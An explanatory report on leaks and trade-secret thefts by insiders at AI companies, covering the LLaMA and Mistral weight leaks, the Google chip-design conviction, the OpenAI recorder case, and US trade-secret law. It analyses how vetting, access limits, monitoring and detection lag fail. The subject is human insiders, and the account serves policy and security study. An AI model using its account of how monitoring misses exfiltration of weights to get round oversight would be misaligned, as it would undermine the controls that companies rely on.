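# Leaks and trade-secret thefts by employees of AI companies, and what they show about trusting insiders

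## What it means to trust insiders at an AI company

An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or secrets. At an AI company, the insiders are the engineers and researchers who build its models, the contractors who work with them, and the outside users who are allowed to try a model on agreed terms. Since 2023, insiders at several well-known AI companies have leaked models or copied confidential files, and others are accused of doing so. Courts have ruled on only a few of these cases, and for much of the rest the public has heard only one side's account.

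The cases matter beyond the companies' own losses because developers use new models internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. One argument for not worrying much about this internal use is that few people are involved, the company has vetted them, and they will answer for any abuse. The strength of that argument depends on what insiders could take, what would stop them, and what happens to those who get caught.

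### What there is to take

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer, and so without the developer's filters, usage logs or power to close an account. A company whose weights are taken still has its own copy but loses control of the model, and no court order can restore that control once copies circulate online. Some of the harm may also fall on people outside the company if the model is good at something dangerous.

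Training methods are the knowledge used to produce a model's weights, including which data to use, how to prepare it, and which experiments failed. A rival still has to train a model to use this knowledge, so it is worth most to one that already has the computing power to train a large model and wants to avoid some expensive mistakes. Its value fades as other laboratories work out the same methods for themselves. But a method can be short enough to remember or explain in conversation, which leaves no file transfer for anyone to notice. Source code, the software a company uses to train and run its models, is harder to memorize. It saves a competitor engineering time and may help an attacker find weak points.

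Stolen chip and data-centre designs do damage more slowly, because a thief has to build something with them first. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026) describes a case involving material on Google's custom AI chips, the network cards that connect its machines, and the software that turns thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its reliance on the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

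Insiders are also trusted with plans. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes an executive conference room usually used to discuss unpublished research, product plans, possible deals, technical progress and dealings with governments. Most of this information goes out of date within months, but until then it could help a competitor time a launch or a foreign state judge how far along an American company is.

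These differences affect what a safeguard has to achieve. A company that discovers a theft of chip designs after a month may still have time to stop anyone from using them, but a month is too long if stolen model weights are already on a public file-sharing network. An insider can also do harm without taking anything, by using an unreleased model for a purpose the company would forbid.

### The four layers of trust

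Companies rely on the good character of the people they trust, but also on four layers of protection, each of which applies at a different time.

Vetting means checking a person's identity, history, finances and outside ties before giving them access, and repeating the checks for as long as the access lasts. A check can miss something, such as a false employment history or an undeclared second job. It can also fail when there is nothing to find yet, because people fall into debt, get an offer, or come to dislike their employer after they are hired. In the Google case, Reuters reported that prosecutors dated the first theft to three years after the engineer joined. Even a thorough check at hiring could not have found a theft he had yet to commit, which is why checks need to be repeated.

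Limits on access determine how much damage a vetting mistake can cause. An engineer who works on the chatbot's interface has no need to read the chip designs, and a researcher who runs experiments on a model may not need to be able to download it. The equivalent for outsiders is gated access, in which the developer releases a model only to approved applicants who accept its terms. Access limits have failed when someone reaches material they didn't need for their work, or when an approved user gives the model to people the developer never approved. Theft is harder to prevent when a person takes only what their job required them to see, because limits tight enough to stop the theft would also have stopped them from doing the job.

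Monitoring means watching what people with access do, through logs, cameras, searches for hidden devices and similar means. The best measure of its failures is the detection lag, the time between the first taking of material and the company's discovery of it. After a short lag the company may be able to recover a laptop before anyone copies its contents, but after a year it can only reconstruct what happened. In the OpenAI case, the dates in the complaint imply that a recorder sat in the conference room for about two days before staff found it. Monitoring fails worst when the company never learns that material was taken, and in those cases the lag can't be measured.

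Accountability is the layer that follows discovery, through dismissal, a civil suit or prosecution. The consequences can extend beyond the individual. In October 2026 the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities that it tied to the Google theft, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Accountability stops a known offender from doing it again and deters others. It fails if the company cannot identify the person responsible, the courts cannot reach them, the case collapses, or the penalty looks small compared with the reward. Even when it works, it comes last, after the secret is out.

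### The trusted-insider argument

Put together, the layers support a claim about risk. The trusted-insider argument holds that internal use carries little risk because the people involved are few, vetted and accountable. Said quickly, it sounds like a single observation about the kind of people who work at these companies. It actually needs several separate claims to be true:

1. Only a few people have access to the company's secrets and unreleased models.
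2. Vetting keeps out most of those who would abuse that access.
3. The people who are let in keep the promises they made in exchange for it.
4. When somebody breaks such a promise, the company notices quickly.
5. Punishment follows a discovered breach, reliably enough and heavily enough to deter others.
6. Whatever harm occurs before the company acts is small, or the company can undo it.

If all six premises hold, internal use carries little risk. Strength in one premise can make up for some weakness in another. For example, a company that could detect and stop a theft within minutes could worry less about its hiring checks. But the premises also depend on each other. A company can't punish a breach that nobody has found, so the fifth premise can be no stronger than the fourth.

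The first premise is only partly reassuring, because "few" may still mean hundreds of people, and for some kinds of harm one is enough. It is also unclear whom to count, since a developer that approves thousands of outside applicants has given access to many people it has never met. The third premise assumes that the two sides agree on what the promise covers. An engineer who changes jobs takes along years of experience, some of it gained on confidential projects, and the old and new employers may disagree in good faith about which parts belong to whom. The sixth premise is more plausible for a product plan than for a set of weights.

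Another problem is that most of the known cases involve people who took something out of a company, while the conclusion is about people who use models inside one. Someone who would never sell a file might still misuse a model, and the reverse is possible too, so using these cases to support or challenge the conclusion requires a separate argument.

### What US law protects

Most of the cases fall under American law, usually trade-secret law. Lawyers told Law360 that companies have turned to trade-secret suits against rivals and former staff because other legal protection for AI technology is relatively weak and competition for engineers is fierce (*In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*).

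The federal rules on trade secrets are in chapter 90 of title 18 of the US Code, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes in full. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret, whether or not it is in physical form, if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

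Trade-secret law protects information only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company that let all its staff copy whatever they liked might have no trade secret to defend in court. Legal accountability therefore depends partly on the company having already put the other layers of trust in place.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court for misappropriation. Misappropriation covers acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone got it by improper means, and disclosing or using a secret without consent in breach of a duty to protect it. Improper means include theft, bribery, deception and electronic espionage, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. The secret must relate to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce, a requirement any commercial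 AI model would meet.

An owner who wins can get an injunction and damages. The damages may cover the owner's loss and the other side's unjust gain, or the court may set a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court may award up to twice that amount in additional damages, plus legal fees. In extraordinary circumstances, it can order the seizure of property without first notifying the accused. The owner has three years to sue from the day it discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence, so a long delay in detection does not by itself defeat the claim.

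The act does not allow a judge to issue an injunction that stops someone from taking a new job. Any conditions the judge places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows. The act also protects whistleblowers, including contractors, who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection does not cover disclosures to journalists.

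The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two criminal offences that cover nearly the same conduct: knowingly stealing a trade secret, copying or sending it without authorisation, or receiving it knowing it was stolen. Both also cover attempts and conspiracies. The offences differ in the state of mind that prosecutors have to prove.

To convict someone of stealing trade secrets under section 1832, prosecutors must prove that the accused intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the owner would be injured. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. An individual faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000 on each count. An organisation faces a fine of up to $5 million or three times the value of the stolen secret, whichever is greater.

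Economic espionage, under section 1831, drops the requirements about economic benefit, injury and commerce. Prosecutors must instead show that the accused intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a foreign "instrumentality", meaning a body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. Helping a private foreign company is not enough by itself. The maximum penalty for an individual rises to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine per count, and the maximum fine for an organisation rises to $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater.

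According to the Congressional Research Service (2014), the maximum fines can be higher when the gain or loss is substantial, and the court must order an offender to pay restitution. Both offences also cover conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if an act that furthered the crime took place in the United States.

Prosecutors do not always use these statutes against an insider. The engineer in the OpenAI case is charged with intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken communications. To prove that charge, the government does not have to show that anything said in the room was a trade secret.

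### How far a case has got

News reports often fail to distinguish between stages of a case that mean very different things. "Complaint" is the most confusing term because it has two uses. In a civil suit, the complaint sets out one side's accusations, which no court has examined when the suit begins. In a criminal case, it is an investigator's sworn statement, and a judge has agreed only that it shows probable cause, which is enough for an arrest but far from proof.

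An indictment is a formal charge from a grand jury, a panel of citizens who decide whether there is probable cause for a trial. They hear the prosecution's evidence, normally without the defence present. Prosecutors can later seek a superseding indictment that replaces the original and adds charges. A verdict comes from a trial jury that has heard both sides. To convict in a federal court, the jurors must all agree that the prosecution has proved every element of the offence beyond a reasonable doubt.

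After a guilty verdict, a judge may still acquit the defendant on a count if no reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence, even when it is read in the way most favourable to the prosecution. Reuters reported that the judge in the Google case acquitted the engineer on the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that he meant or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood. An acquittal of this sort may concern a single unproven element of the offence, so the accused may still have taken the files. The engineer is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

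Dismissal applies mostly to civil suits. A judge who dismisses a suit at the outset usually assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would violate the law, so the ruling does not establish what happened. After a dismissal without prejudice, the plaintiff can try again with a better complaint, while a dismissal with prejudice permanently bars the same claim unless it is overturned on appeal. Parties who settle often agree to a dismissal with prejudice, so the term alone does not show which side did better.

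The table lists the main cases by the year each became public, which can be well after the conduct. "Allegedly" marks an accusation that no court has upheld. The plea and trial date in the OpenAI recorder case come from *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix).

| Year | Company | What was taken | Relation to the company | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
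| 2023 | Meta | Weights of the LLaMA models | Presumably an approved outside user | No known charge or suit against the leaker |
| 2024 | Mistral | Weights of an early model | Employee of a customer with early access | No known charge or suit |
| 2024 | Google | Chip and data-centre designs, and related software | Employee | Seven theft convictions stand; judge overturned seven espionage convictions; appeal under way |
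| 2024 | OpenAI | An internal document on safety, by the researcher's own account | Employee | Dismissal from the job; no known charge |
| 2025 | xAI | Confidential files on its AI technology, allegedly | Engineer leaving for OpenAI | Civil suit, filed August 2025 |
| 2025 | xAI | Source code and data-centre know-how, allegedly | Former employees whom OpenAI hired | Civil suit against OpenAI; judge dismissed the first complaint in February 2026 |
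| 2026 | Google and other technology firms | Files on processor security, allegedly sent to Iran | Employees | Indictment, February 2026 |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Conversations in an executive conference room, allegedly | Employee | Charge of interception, not trade-secret theft; plea of not guilty; trial due in January 2027 |

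## Three readings of what the cases show

People have read the eight cases in the table in three ways. Some think that trusting insiders mostly works, because few insiders abuse that trust and those who do get caught. Others think that trusting insiders is failing, and that the table lists only the failures that were discovered. A third group doubts that much of the record concerns betrayal. They see companies fighting over engineers, officials who distrust foreigners, and employers who dislike having their business discussed in public.

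Most of the people who expressed these views were commenting on a single arrest or ruling. Several were defending an employer or asking the government to do more. Each reading therefore combines comments from different people, who might not agree about much else.

### Trust largely holds

In November 2026, reporters asked OpenAI about former employees' claims that its managers had ignored warnings about weak security. The company's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that its recent actions "show that programme doing its job: identifying risks and responding decisively", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). She did not specify which actions, but the best-known one was the discovery of the recorder in the executive conference room. The US Department of Justice says that staff found the device about two days after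 someone installed it, and that the arrest came nine days later.

Widmann's reply implies that the fair test of a company's security is how soon it discovers a breach and how much the person gets away with, because no company can stop every employee from trying to leak or steal. A bank that catches a teller stealing has not shown that hiring tellers was a mistake. By this standard, discovering a breach early can count in favour of a company's security.

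The companies also point to the effort they put in. In 2024, after news that a hacker had stolen secrets from OpenAI, its security chief, Matt Knight, said the company had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT" (The Star, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, 2024). Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, which are the first three of the four layers of trust (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026). It has also recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Neither company said in these statements how many attempts it had stopped or missed.

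This reading is persuasive largely because so few insiders seem to have abused their access. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people had access to something worth stealing and ten of them abused it. Then 99.9% did not, and a manager who trusted the next engineer would almost always be right to. The true numbers are uncertain, but eight cases in four years is few for an industry that includes companies as large as Google and Meta.

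Self-interest may explain why the list is short. An engineer with access to a leading model has a well-paid career and often owns shares in the employer, whose value depends partly on keeping its lead over rivals. Getting caught with stolen files puts both at risk. The sums at stake have also grown. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and AsiaOne described stock-market plans that would make OpenAI and Anthropic two of the most valuable companies in the world. A thief would have to expect a very large reward to risk that much.

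Wealth can also weaken an employee's tie to the company, though. An employee who has sold their shares has less to lose, and so does one who is about to leave for a competitor. Outsiders can make offers too. AsiaOne reported that the engineer accused of planting the recorder was regularly in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had been trying to hire the engineer for an AI start-up in Saudi Arabia. Pay and shares deter theft only when they outweigh what the other side offers. A government can offer things that an employer can't, and it can also make threats.

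In most of the known cases someone has identified the person responsible, or at least the person accused, but this is weaker support than it first appears. The table can't include thefts that nobody discovered, so it would mostly contain caught offenders whether companies caught nearly all of them or only a few. The two-day discovery at OpenAI is better evidence because it gives some idea of how quickly one company can notice something amiss, but it concerns a physical object in a room, and most secrets are taken as files.

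If this reading is right, it supports the trusted-insider argument fairly directly. Someone who could sell a company's secrets for a lot of money, and doesn't, has shown some resistance to temptation. It would be odd if the same person used an unreleased model for something the company forbids, where the reward is usually less obvious. The inference is reasonable but loose, because cutting corners with a tool they use every day may not feel like a betrayal.

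Physical and technical barriers make the cases harder to interpret. According to Constantin, Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. If thefts are rare because of locked doors and restricted permissions, the short list of cases is evidence that these barriers work, but it is little evidence of how the same employees would behave without them.

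### Trust is failing, and the known cases are a minimum

Within days of the OpenAI arrest, a former CIA official told CNBC that the case was "probably the tip of the iceberg". The remark appears in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), a digest of that week's press coverage. The official asked for anonymity because the information was not public, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Amy Zegart, a Stanford professor who studies intelligence, also expected more cases "because these companies are so important", a reason that anyone can assess.

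She argues that as AI becomes more valuable to governments, foreign intelligence services will put more effort into getting it, and an insider is one of the obvious routes. In July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official in the George W. Bush administration, asked the House Intelligence Committee to take the point of view of China's Ministry of State Security. A spy there today, he said, is "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Stolen research lets a country catch up technologically without paying for all the experiments behind it.

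At the same hearing, H. R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said that American counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". He said the campaign against terrorism after September 2001 had drawn people and money away from tracking China's efforts to place spies inside American firms. Cilluffo thought that spies' targets had changed too. The government used to hold most of the important secrets, and its agencies were responsible for guarding them, but a growing share now belongs to private companies. If both men are right, more spies are targeting AI companies while the agencies that might catch them have been focused on terrorism.

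Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, gave the same committee a longer version of the argument in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*. He compared today's laboratories with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies got into that project even though the government had hidden it in the New Mexico desert. He argued that AI companies are much more exposed because their employees "travel, change jobs, publish research", and work with contractors and cloud providers. He accepted that this openness helps American innovation, and he wanted security measures to protect it along with civil liberties.

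Feith then turned to Linwei Ding, also known as Leon, the engineer in the Google case. He said that people should treat the case as "a warning, not merely a successful prosecution", and he cared about what the government and the industry had learned from it and changed. He wanted companies to pay attention to privileged access, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity, and he wanted the government to help them with vetting and investigations. Although they were discussing different cases, Widmann sees catching someone as a sign that the system works, while Feith sees it as a sign that the person got far enough to need catching.

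American officials responded to the OpenAI arrest in similar terms. In the US Department of Justice's announcement, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, called the protection of American AI "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities", and the local US attorney, Craig Missakian, called it a matter of national security. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, praised the president's leadership on AI. These statements come from the people who made the arrest, and no jury has yet heard the accusations. According to a Washington Post report excerpted by Slashdot, the government has not said whether the accused man acted alone or for a foreign state.

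Several security researchers drew a narrower lesson, telling DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that AI companies need tighter controls on which employees can reach sensitive information. That advice makes sense even if the engineer turns out to have acted on nobody's behalf, because a company can limit who gets near a meeting room without knowing who sent an intruder into it.

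Some former employees blame the companies. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because they care more about moving fast than about being secure, even from the country's greatest adversaries. Others told reporters that they had warned OpenAI's leaders for years and that the recorder did not surprise them. This charge is more awkward than Feith's because if competition pushes companies to spend too little on security, it also gives them a reason to sound more confident than they should, which makes their assurances weaker evidence.

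A disclosure by Anthropic fits this reading. In the filing it made before its stock-market listing, the company wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of the same, according to Constantin. It also warned that competitors or state-backed actors could put pressure on staff after they join. In such filings, companies list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning about pressure may be routine caution. But the statement about false identities describes something that has already happened, though it leaves open whether any of these applicants got past Anthropic's checks undetected.

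The claim that the known cases are a minimum is almost a truism if it counts only proven thefts. But only the Google case in the table has ended in a criminal conviction, and some of the accusations in the others may turn out to be false. The table could therefore overstate the wrongdoing in the cases it lists and still miss a great deal more. People who expect a large hidden total need a further reason, such as evidence that companies are slow to notice theft or keep quiet when they do.

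Even without any hidden cases, a low rate of abuse may be too high. In the invented figures used earlier, one person in a thousand abuses access. If each of 2,000 employees has that chance independently of the others, the probability that at least one will abuse access is about 86%. A shop that loses a little stock to dishonest staff can judge the problem by the proportion who steal, but a company cannot recall model weights once a copy is circulating, so it has to care whether anyone steals them at all. Someone can therefore believe that nearly every insider is honest and still think that trust is failing.

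The witnesses' testimony has its own weaknesses. Many of them are former security officials who know a lot about spying, but they
have spent their careers in agencies that would grow if Congress took their advice. They also discussed threats other than insiders. Feith separately listed outside hacking and distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model, and better defences against insiders would do little to stop either.

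The legal outcome of the one proved theft has also changed since some officials began citing it. According to *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony* (Macias, 2026), a former CIA officer told senators in April 2026 that a Google engineer had stolen AI secrets for China and used them to build a company. Feith's written testimony likewise described a conviction for economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage verdicts that August, so the case is now weaker evidence about who was behind the theft.

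### Much of the record is about something other than betrayal

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, lost the first round of its lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret litigator at Beck Reed Riden, told the news site Ars Technica that the ruling came down to the principle that "hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing trade secrets from one". Her law firm reproduced her remarks.

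Tishler explained that to hold the new employer liable under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, xAI had to show that OpenAI had received and used its secrets. "Suspicious timing, aggressive recruiting, and even downloaded files are not enough on their own," she said. The judge, Rita Lin, found that xAI's complaint contained no facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged its recruits to hand over secrets. Tishler expected AI companies to welcome the ruling, because they compete hard for engineers and would rather not risk a lawsuit with every hire.

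A company may sue for reasons that have little to do with recovering a secret. The threat of a suit can discourage rivals from hiring its employees and make those employees nervous about leaving. To the extent that such motives explain the turn to trade-secret suits that lawyers described to Law360, the number of suits will rise when competition for engineers increases, even if theft does not, which would make it a poor measure of how often employees betray trust.

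This argument is limited because Tishler was talking about what it takes to make the hiring company pay. An engineer may have copied files, and so broken the former employer's trust, even if the new employer never saw them. A ruling in favour of OpenAI is therefore only indirect evidence about the conduct of the people it hired.

The second part of this reading concerns nationality. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and related offences linked to China. It drew widespread criticism for its treatment of researchers of Chinese origin, and the Biden administration shut it down. At a panel in June 2026, the former federal prosecutor Robert Fisher said "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0", according to Samson (2026), in *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*. Fisher added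 that most of the new investigations had not yet led to formal charges. Immigration lawyers and activists also complained of a return of the China Initiative to Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*.

Fisher and the other critics were speaking about academics and scientists, so their evidence does not directly concern employees of AI companies, but the OpenAI arrest brought a similar dispute into the industry. According to press reports excerpted by Slashdot, Palmer Luckey, head of the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire argued again that technology companies should concentrate on hiring American citizens. Maguire wrote that Silicon Valley had shown "maximum openness and maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft". Inside OpenAI, staff discussed whether the government might now press the company to stop hiring foreigners. In a separate dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon's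 chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had already cited the company's reliance on staff with ties to China as one of his department's concerns.

Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, had made the opposite case that April. She called foreign employees a "national strategic asset" and wanted a faster route to citizenship for them. She also said that only half of the world's 300 top AI researchers were American. If the same is true of people with access to secrets, about half of the offenders would come from abroad even if nationality had no effect on honesty.

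Uneven scrutiny can bias the list further. Investigators who examine one group more closely than another will find more wrongdoing in it, even if wrongdoing is just as common in the other. They will also bring more weak cases against its members. A long list of foreign suspects might then reflect where investigators had looked. None of this shows that any particular suspect is innocent. Foreign governments do sometimes pressure their citizens abroad, which gives companies a reason other than prejudice to consider foreign ties.

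The ruling in the Google case gives critics of the espionage cases their best support from a court. Judge Vince Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" when he acquitted him of espionage, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Prosecutors had portrayed Ding as a spy but proved only theft by an employee with his own business ambitions. Even so, Google lost control of files it had trusted him with, whether or not he meant to help Beijing.

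An employer may regard any unauthorised disclosure as disloyal, while the employee who made it may think that the public or a regulator needed to know. Congress partly accepted the employee's view when it protected people who report suspected crimes in confidence to officials or lawyers. In 2024 an OpenAI researcher lost his job after, by his own account, sharing a document about safety. His case differs from that of someone who sells chip designs, even if both broke a confidentiality rule.

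The complaints about OpenAI's security raise the same difficulty. Five people told reporters how the company stored its code and who could read it, according to AsiaOne. If any of them had promised to keep such details secret, a strict count would include them as offenders. Yet they were describing weaknesses that a thief could exploit, and OpenAI has since begun work on its internal security. Counting them with thieves could make a company look less secure because its staff had tried to improve its security.

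These arguments apply to five of the eight cases in the table. The two xAI suits arose from competition for staff, the 2024 dismissal at OpenAI concerned disclosure, and the two prosecutions of 2026 involve alleged foreign links that no jury has considered. The arguments do much less to explain away the other three cases. The leaks of the weights of LLaMA and Mistral's early model did not result from anyone changing jobs, and a jury found that Ding had stolen from Google. Without the first five cases, the record is shorter but still includes some of the most serious losses.

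### Where the readings part

Setting aside the doubtful cases would seem to support the view that insiders can be trusted, since it leaves fewer offenders. It would not persuade anyone who worries about undetected thefts. The readings also overlap, since a person could think that prosecutors exaggerate foreign espionage, that most engineers are honest, and that companies would still miss a careful thief. People actually disagree about eight more specific questions.

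1. Do approved recipients keep their promises? Both model leaks began with access that a developer had given to people outside the company. Someone who thinks that trust holds can treat this as a separate problem, because a developer knows far less about an applicant or a customer than about its own staff. Someone who thinks that trust is failing will answer that employees get access on much the same basis, by promising not to pass things on.

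2. Is theft noticed? The claim that offenders get caught assumes that companies usually find out when material leaves, and find out while they can still do something about it. The detection lag in the Google case bears directly on this, as does the way in which the company finally learned of the theft. A discovery by routine monitoring would be more reassuring than one that depended on luck.

3. Could vetting have caught it? The answer depends on whether the accused engineers already had hidden ties or false histories when they were hired, or acquired their motives later. There is also the question of whether closer attention to foreign ties would pick out dangerous people or simply foreign ones.

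4. Is leaving with files a betrayal? The answer may depend on what the files were, whether the person meant to keep them, and whether anyone used them. It may also differ between the engineer and the new employer. People who regard most of these suits as skirmishes over staff need to explain the downloads, and people who regard them as theft need to show more than a suspiciously timed resignation.

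5. Does punishment follow? Deterrence works through what a would-be thief expects to happen, so a prosecution that ends in a light sentence or a partial acquittal may deter fewer people than the announcement of the arrest did. Leakers whom nobody has sued or charged matter here too. So does the possibility that losing a career is enough of a penalty without any help from the courts.

6. Do leaks to the press and the public count as broken trust? Someone who thinks that insiders owe loyalty only to their employer will count every one of them. Someone who thinks that they also owe something to the public will want to know what the leak revealed, who received it, and whether the employee had a safer way to raise the matter. The choice changes the size of the record before anyone starts to interpret it.

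7. Do companies still depend on trust? Restricted buildings and narrower permissions reduce the number of people whose honesty matters. If these measures work well enough, the past behaviour of trusted staff becomes a poor guide to future risk, in either direction. But engineers need access to build and run the models, and the people who administer the locks have access of their own, so it is unclear how far this process can go.

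8. What can the known cases say about the unknown ones? A short list of cases could mean that few thefts happen or that companies discover few of them. To choose between these explanations, people have to make assumptions about how often theft goes unseen, and they tend to make different ones. There is a further gap between stealing a model and misusing it at work, and a complete list of thefts would not close it.

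## Whether approved recipients keep their promises: the LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA on 24 February 2023. The company explained in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that few researchers could afford to train or run large models, which made it hard for outsiders to study problems such as bias and made-up facts. The four LLaMA models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, or individual weights. They were small for their ability, so a university laboratory had some chance of running one. "To maintain integrity and prevent misuse", Meta would approve applicants case by case and allow only research. Academics could apply, as could people in government, civil society organisations and industry laboratories.

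Recipients also had to accept Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which allowed them to copy, adapt and distribute the software only for non-commercial research. They could not transfer the licence or help anyone else use the software commercially, and any breach would end their rights automatically. Posting the weights publicly is much harder to defend under these terms than giving a copy to a colleague, which a recipient might have argued was allowed.

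Meta did not make the limits sound strict. It began its announcement by saying it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA. The same day, Guillaume Lample, one of the researchers releasing the models, tweeted that the weights were "open and available" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New Facebook/Meta LLMs*, 2023).

Approval does not seem to have been hard to get. Applicants gave Meta an email address and the company vetted them, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald. *A Story of Rise and Fall*, a personal account, describes one applicant with no relevant affiliation who got the weights "without much trouble". That is a single recollection, but the scale of the release also makes it unlikely that Meta looked closely at each applicant. The New York Times (2023) later reported that Meta had released LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon received more than 100,000 requests.

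### How LLaMA got out

On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a torrent link to the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file by torrent also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy for a company to remove. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, compared the files with Meta's official release and found that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone asked Meta, on the company's public code page, to add the torrent link.

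The leaker sped up the spread of the models by mistakenly including in the torrent the download link that Meta had sent them. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, began downloading the torrent, found that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. He found the link, which still worked, and publicized it. By his account, Meta shut the link off within two hours, and 90 minutes later he had put a complete copy on another company's servers. He assumed that thousands of people then got the models from there. Meta reacted quickly, but Presser was publicizing the link, and by then Meta could no longer stop the torrent.

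A Meta spokesperson told Vice (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*) that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but that the company believed its way of releasing models still balanced responsibility with openness. Meta would not tell The Verge where the leak came from or whether the files were genuine. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research.

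Meta tried to get copies taken down. Clement Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, publicised one of Meta's takedown requests and cautioned users against uploading the weights. In a notice of 20 March 2023, an agent for Meta asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove Presser's download tool and take action against his account. GitHub applied the request to the original repository and its copies, 403 in all.

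The notice relied on copyright and did not mention trade secrets. Meta might have struggled to show that it had taken reasonable measures to keep the weights secret, because thousands of recipients had accepted a licence with no confidentiality clause.

Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, and no suit or charge against them has come to light. Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker. He guessed that the company had generated a separate link for each approved person, so it could look up the one in the torrent. If he was right, Meta may know who it was and have chosen not to act publicly. There is no evidence that a Meta employee was responsible, and Presser doubted it. The link suggests that the leaker was an approved applicant, although someone else could have obtained an applicant's link or files.

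In June, Hawley and Blumenthal (2023), the senior Republican and the Democratic chair of a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what safeguards it had used to stop the weights from spreading, and what it had done since to track the model's use. They wrote that, given how light the protections seemed, Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated".

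The New York Times reported that Meta's legal and policy teams had resisted the release, partly because the technology might reach people with bad intentions and Meta would be blamed. The senators wanted answers by 15 June, but Meta does not appear to have published a reply. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the senators' letter, according to VentureBeat, but told a company meeting that Meta remained committed to open science.

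### Mistral and its customer

In January 2024, a model from the French AI company Mistral leaked online under the name Miqu, and an anonymous user posted a link to the files on 4chan the same day, according to The Decoder. VentureBeat reported that some users suspected a publicity stunt because Mistral often released models with little announcement. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then attributed the leak to an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers".

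Mensch said in a statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms ‘leak’ of new open source AI model*, that the model was an old one. Mistral had built it from Llama 2, a later Meta model, to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked copy was quantised, or compressed to run on less powerful computers, and watermarked with an identifying mark.

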